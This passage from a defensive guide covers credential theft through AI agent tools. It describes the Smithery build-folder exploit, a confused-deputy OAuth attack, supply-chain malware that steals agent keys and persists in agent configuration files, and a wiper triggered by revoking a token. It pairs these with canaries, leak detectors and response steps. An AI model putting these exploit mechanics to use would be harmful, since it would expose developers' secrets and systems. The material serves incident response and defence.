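Anyone could submit a server to Smithery as a GitHub repository, and Smithery built it into a container. A settings file in the repository specified the folder to build from, but Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the repository. GitGuardian's researchers specified the folder above the repository, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. The build copied everything in that directory into the researchers' container, and their build instructions sent the contents out.

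The home directory held a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers. Smithery used the token to store container images, but it also gave control over the machines. The researchers could list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run commands on them as administrator. They recorded the network traffic on one server and found a user's key for the Brave search service in an incoming request.

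GitGuardian concluded that an attacker could have collected the keys of thousands of users. It demonstrated this with one captured key and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw. It reported the problem on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and completed the fix on 15 June.

A token that could only store images would have stopped the attack at the build machine. GitGuardian found that most of the hosted servers relied on users' static keys instead of OAuth. This made the danger worse, because an attacker could have kept using those keys long after Smithery fixed the flaw. OAuth would have reduced the damage but not ruled it out, since thieves also stole OAuth tokens in bulk from the sales software company Salesloft in 2025.

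A server hosted by the service itself is safer than one hosted by a third party. The error-monitoring company Sentry, for example, hosts its own server. Sentry already has its customers' data, so no additional company receives a key. If only a third party hosts a server for the service, the user should give that server a scoped key that no other tool uses.

Hosted servers that connect users to an outside service are also open to what MCP's guidance calls the confused deputy problem. Such a server may use one identity at the outside service for all its users. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store the approval in a cookie and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register a client with the hosted server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the login completes without a consent page and the authorization code goes to the attacker.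 MCP therefore requires the hosted server to get the user's consent separately for each client.

### The example workstation with a broker

On the example workstation, each of the four tools runs in its own container and can read one credential. The developer now adds a broker outside the containers and gives it the code-hosting token, the database password and the email token. The developer also moves the payment key from the project's .env file into the broker, and the project's own program sends its payment requests through the broker.

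| Tool | Credentials readable before | Credentials readable now | Credentials it can still use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code hosting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Database | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Email | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four together | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The files tool has no network access, so it can't reach the broker to use the payment key. The database tool holds a session token, but only the broker accepts it, so it isn't counted in the table.

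The broker now holds four credentials, which makes it the most valuable target on the machine. The other six credentials are still in plain files outside the containers, and an agent with an unrestricted terminal could read them and perhaps the broker's store too.

### Misuse of access that a tool needs

The three tools with network access can still do harm without reading a credential. A hijacked code-hosting tool can publish private code, a database tool can copy the customer table into its answers, and an email tool can forward confidential messages. The postmark-mcp theft would still have worked with a broker, because the extra recipient was in the body of an otherwise ordinary request.

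A broker that reads the request body could have refused any recipient the user had not approved. According to Tuttle, Vercel's system can forward chosen requests to a program written by the customer, which can inspect their contents. But someone has to write such rules for every service and update them when the service changes.

A tool can also turn temporary use into lasting access. GitHub's API lets a program with sufficient permissions add an SSH key to the user's account. A malicious tool could add its author's key through the broker, and the attacker would still have access after the tool was removed. The broker should therefore refuse requests to create keys or tokens, invite users or set up mail forwarding, and the token it uses should also lack those permissions.

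Docker's sandboxes forward the user's SSH agent by default, although the newest kind of agent package has to request it. Forwarding lets programs inside the sandbox log in to any server that accepts one of the user's keys and that the network rules let them reach. A developer whose tools don't use SSH can turn forwarding off.

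## Detecting a leak and replacing what was taken

Even a confined tool with a key that has limited permissions can leak something. If it does, its owner has to work out what the tool did and cancel every secret it could reach. Two attacks on developer tools in 2026 show how much this work depends on records made before the theft.

### MemTensor: the installation date doesn't settle exposure

On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. One is an npm plugin for the OpenClaw agent and the other is a Python package. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the plugin launched the malware each time the agent's gateway (its long-running main process) started and each time the agent recalled a memory. The plugin gave the malware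 the gateway's environment variables and, at each recall, the user's prompt. The Python package launched the malware as soon as a program imported the package's main module.

林 (2026) points out in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* that the malware did not use an installation script. Someone who installed the plugin but never started the agent therefore probably lost nothing. The exposure lasts from the first time the malware runs until its last process stops, so anyone who kept using the plugin could have lost keys they added days after installing it.

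Checking only the installed version can also miss an earlier infection. Plugin versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. A machine that updated from 0.1.21 to 0.1.22 now has a clean version, but the malware may already have run. Old copies of the lock file can show the earlier version.

### Nx Console: a few minutes were enough

Nx Console is an extension for Visual Studio Code and related editors such as Cursor. According to *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), an attacker uploaded a malicious version to Microsoft's marketplace at 12:30 UTC on 18 May 2026. A maintainer received a routine notification email at 12:36, realized that nobody had planned a release, and withdrew the version at 12:47. A second marketplace, Open VSX, sends no such emails, and the malicious version stayed there until 13:09.

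The malware ran when the extension activated, so an automatic update could deliver it without any action by the user. It searched for SSH keys, .env files and logins for GitHub, npm and cloud services, and took the contents of any active session in 1Password's command-line program. According to VentureBeat (2026), it also looked for Claude Code's settings file, which can hold keys.

Microsoft counted 28 installs of the extension, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. The install count may leave out updates, and one machine can activate an extension several times, so neither number is a count of victims. One victim was a GitHub employee. Attackers used that person's device to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026).

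The attacker could publish the extension because of an earlier theft. On 11 May, an Nx contributor installed a malicious npm package, which stole the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. The attacker then worked in Nx's repositories for days, deleting records of automated jobs to hide the activity. Signs of this were in GitHub's audit log for a week, but nobody was reading it.

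The contributor's project required new packages to be at least seven days old, which should have prevented the first theft because the malicious package was 77 minutes old. But the project used a version of the package manager pnpm that predated this setting and ignored it without a warning. Such a rule is worth testing by trying to install a package published that day.

### What to record before an incident

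Five kinds of record make it possible to reconstruct a theft.

| Record | What to include | What it helps establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed tools | Source, version, file hashes and the date of each change | Whether a malicious version was ever on the machine |
| Processes | Command, parent process, start time and end time | When the malicious code ran |
| File access | Which program opened each credential file, and when | Which secrets it probably read |
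| Connections | Program, destination, time and amount of data, including DNS lookups | When data left and where it went |
| Credential use | Time, network address, client program and action | Whether a thief has used a stolen secret |

Searching for malware by version and hash is more reliable than searching by file name alone, since the second malicious release in the agent-framework hijack used different file names from the first.

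Process records have to capture each program's parent when the program starts. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) describes malware that launched a separate process designed to outlive its parent. An hour later, a list of running processes would have shown an ordinary-looking Node.js program with no visible link to the compromised package.

Logging access only to the credential files in the inventory is more practical than logging every file a coding agent opens, which would produce far too much data. Linux can do this with its audit system and Windows with file-access auditing. An alert can then fire when an unexpected program opens one of these files, for example when a mail server rather than an SSH client reads an SSH key.

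The services keep records of credential use. Giving each tool its own key makes these logs much easier to read, because every entry then points to one tool. It also helps to record which client program made each request. Hsu found that the stolen GitHub token first appeared in requests from a JavaScript library and, four days later, in requests from a Python one. Automatically sending GitHub's audit log to a monitoring system requires an enterprise plan, but a small team can still read the log once a week.

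Malware running with the user's permissions can delete logs on the user's machine, so copies should go to a different machine. The copies should cover at least a few months, since the malicious Paperclip skills went unnoticed for three weeks.

### Canary credentials

Ordinary alerts miss many of the routes by which secrets leave, but a canary credential can reveal a theft even if the transfer went undetected. A canary is a decoy secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use it suggests that someone has stolen it. A typical canary is a real AWS key for an account with no permissions. When a thief tries it, AWS rejects the request and logs it, and a monitoring service emails the owner. Decoy secrets planted in prompts exposed the thefts at three AI providers in the same way.

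Canaries belong where a thief would look for real secrets, such as the .env file, the .aws folder and the host application's configuration file. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) places its test canaries in .env and settings files, with a different random ending for each task, so that a leaked canary identifies the task it came from. A defender can similarly plant a different canary in each tool's container to identify which tool's container a leak came from. The paper's canaries begin with "CANARY", which works in a laboratory, but a real thief would recognize them as fake.

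Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of catching a thief. Suppose a thief can see m real credentials and k canaries, can't tell them apart, and picks one at random. If the alert fails with probability β, the chance of detection is:

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

The example workstation has ten real credentials. The table assumes that the alert never fails and extends the formula to a thief who tries three different credentials.

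| Canaries planted | Chance of detection after one try | After three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17% | 45% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

A single canary credential is enough to raise an alert if a thief tests everything, but a thief who knows which credential to use may never trigger it. The attacker in the Nx case used a GitHub token almost at once, and a fake AWS key would not have helped unless the attacker tried it too.

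Canaries work best alongside a credential broker. If a tool's container holds no real keys, every key a thief takes from it is either a canary or one of the broker's placeholders. Detection then depends almost entirely on whether the thief tries a key and the alert works.

Canaries miss several kinds of theft:

- A thief may copy secrets and sell them weeks later, so the alert comes long after the theft.
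- Thieves can run the same scanners that defenders use. *PHANTOM* (2026) groups these into tools that look for known patterns, tools that look for randomness, and tools that use machine learning. A thief who filters stolen data this way may discard a canary that doesn't look like a real key.
- A tool that misuses its own access, as postmark-mcp did, never needs to touch a canary.
- A canary in the home folder reveals nothing about a tool whose container can't read that folder.

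Canary credentials can also cause false alarms. A coding agent that finds a fake cloud key in .env may try to use it for a legitimate task. The owner should keep a list of the canaries, but not on the machine they protect.

### Measured detection rates

Chauhan and Revankar also tested whether software can catch a model leaking a canary in its replies. Their detector found every leaked canary and raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only a small set of scenarios. The study did not cover secrets passed in tool arguments or software that is itself compromised. The weather-server example and most of the thefts by malicious packages used those routes, so the perfect score is little evidence that the detector would catch such thefts.

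Another detector examined the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. On the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 7B, this detector scored 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many leaks a detector catches with how many of its warnings are correct. A plain text search scored 0.51, largely because a model can encode a secret before writing it out. The activity detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, against 8% for text search. At those rates, an agent that makes 200 model requests a day would trigger about three false alarms a day with the activity detector and 16 with text search.

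This method needs access to the model's internals, so users of a hosted model can't use it themselves. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary, and their test conditions were favorable because they knew where the credentials were.

### When revoking a token deletes the user's files

Revoking a stolen token as soon as the theft is discovered can cause some malware to delete everything in the user's home directory. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a background program, installed by the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen token still worked and deleted the home directory if it didn't. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports the same mechanism in a package that attackers hijacked on 8 October 2026.

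SANS Internet Storm Center therefore recommends disconnecting the machine without shutting it down, copying the evidence, removing the background program, and only then replacing credentials. Copying the evidence is urgent because the program deletes itself after about 24 hours.

The procedure below revokes credentials earlier, from a different computer. This should be safe while the infected machine is offline, because the background program can't detect that the token has stopped working. It is not safe if another infected machine with the same token is still online. The owner therefore has to disconnect every affected machine first and keep them all offline until the program is gone. Where that is impossible, for example on a shared build server, SANS's order is better.

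SANDWORM_MODE has the opposite trap and can delete files when it loses its connection. Anyone who knows the name of the malicious package should look up its advisory on another device before touching the machine. If there is no advisory yet and the machine is virtual, it is best to pause it, which stops the malware and preserves the machine's memory. Cutting the power to a physical computer protects the files from both traps but loses the contents of memory. The owner should then read the disk from another system, because starting the computer normally could restart the malware.

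### The response, step by step

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect the cable, Wi-Fi and any VPN, unless a trap like SANDWORM_MODE's makes a shutdown safer. This stops further theft and cuts off an attacker who is controlling the machine remotely.

2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the malicious package, lock files, agent configuration, logs and the list of running processes to an external drive, without running any of the copied programs. From a clean machine, save the logs of the affected services too. In the AsyncAPI attack, someone deleted the record of the job that published the malware, and the page that had received the stolen tokens ended up containing only the word "Hello". If two people are available, one can do this while the other starts on the next two steps.

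3. **List what the tool could read.** Start from the inventory, using the settings that applied when the malware ran. Then add tokens it could have requested, and any secrets inside the accounts it could open. A stolen code-hosting token may expose a database password that somebody saved in a private repository.

4. **Revoke credentials from a clean machine.** Malware on the infected machine could steal the replacements as the user creates them. Start with credentials that can create others, because a thief could otherwise use one to make a new key after the owner has replaced the rest. If the malware spreads through packages, SANS Internet Storm Center puts the npm token first to stop it from infecting other people. Creating a new key does not normally cancel the old one, so the owner has to do both. For npm, npm's *Revoking access tokens* explains how to list all of an account's tokens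 and delete them.

5. **End live sessions.** Do this on each service separately, because a new password may not log out a thief who has a stolen browser cookie. Temporary cloud tokens may also keep working until they expire, even after the owner deletes the key that requested them.

6. **Search for use of the stolen secrets.** Check each service's log from the first time the malware could have run until the revocation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests looking for unexpected copying of repositories, administrative actions, changes to login settings and suspicious commits, especially from automated accounts. Deleted job records are another warning sign.

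7. **Remove persistence from the agent's configuration.** The AsyncAPI malware added itself to .claude/settings.json and .vscode/tasks.json so that it could run again later. Look for unfamiliar MCP servers, hooks and startup tasks in every host application and every project folder. This matters even if the machine is about to be erased, because a developer may copy those folders to the new one, and colleagues may download the same files from a shared repository.

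8. **Rebuild the machine.** Reinstall the operating system, install reviewed versions of the tools, and restore documents rather than the whole home folder. The Nx Console malware tried to change which users have administrator rights on Linux, and it is hard to prove that no such change remains. Put the new credentials on the machine only after this step.

A common mistake is to uninstall the tool and stop there. The attacker still has the secrets. Their code may also still be running in a separate process, or an altered configuration file may launch it again. Restoring the old agent configuration from a backup can also bring that code back.

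### Replacing ten credentials or one

Suppose a malicious release of any one of the four tools ran on the example workstation with its default settings. It could have read all ten credentials, so the developer has to replace all ten, even if the logs show that the malware opened only some of the files. Logs can be incomplete, and a wrong guess leaves the thief with a working key. A reasonable order would be:

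| Order | Credential | Why it comes here | What to look for afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cloud access key | May be able to create users and keys | Unknown users, keys and machines |
| 2 | Azure login | Can request tokens for other resources | New permissions and app passwords |
| 3 | Code-hosting token | May be able to add SSH keys and change build jobs | New keys, changed jobs, deleted job records |
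| 4 | Email token | Can give access to password-reset messages | Forwarding rules and unexpected resets |
| 5 | npm token | Can publish malicious packages | Releases nobody planned |
| 6 | SSH private key | Opens servers that may hold more secrets | Extra keys on each server |
| 7 | Docker login | May be able to replace software images | Changed images |
| 8 | Payment key | May be able to move money | Unknown refunds and payouts |
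| 9 | Database password | Gives access to customer data | Large exports and new accounts |
| 10 | Model provider's key | Mostly lets a thief run up a bill | Unexplained usage |

The order in which to replace stolen credentials depends on what each one permits. A payment key that can send money to a new account should be among the first, and so should the npm token if the malware is a worm. If each replacement takes ten minutes, replacing ten credentials would take 100 minutes, and a thief could use the last one for almost all of that time.

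If each tool had run in its own container, the developer would have to replace only one credential, which takes ten minutes, and search one service log. With a broker, the developer might have no key to replace, but would still have to check the broker's log for anything the tool did or created.

A plugin that runs inside the host application, as MemTensor's did inside OpenClaw, can read all ten credentials if the host has no sandbox, even when every MCP server has its own container.

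### Judging whether recovery is complete

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was a victim of the same attack that led to the Nx theft. It detected the attack on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced many tokens. In its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, the company says it believed it had replaced every credential involved, but it had missed one token, which the attackers used to get in.

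A feeling of having finished is therefore weak evidence. It is better to have a second person go through the inventory and confirm that:

- Every credential the tool could have read has a recorded revocation time, and the service now rejects the old one.
- The list includes tokens the malware could have requested and secrets stored inside the accounts it could open.
- No unexplained users, keys, connected apps or forwarding rules remain in those accounts.
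- Someone has read the service logs for the whole exposure and explained every unusual entry.
- Every machine that ran the malicious version has a new operating system, and its agent configuration matches a reviewed copy.

Failed attempts to use a key after its revocation suggest that a thief has it and that the revocation worked. If an attempt succeeds, the revocation is incomplete. If logs are missing or don't go back far enough, the owner can't rule out misuse during the period they don't cover and should treat everything the credential could reach as exposed.

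Monitoring has to continue after the secrets are replaced. *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (Wales, 2026) describes how GitHub replaced its most important secrets on 18 and 19 May, then kept checking the replacements and watching for further activity. On 26 May it announced that it was also replacing the key that proves updates to its self-hosted product are genuine. Customers had to install the matching public key before they could accept new updates, so completing this change depended on thousands of people outside the company.
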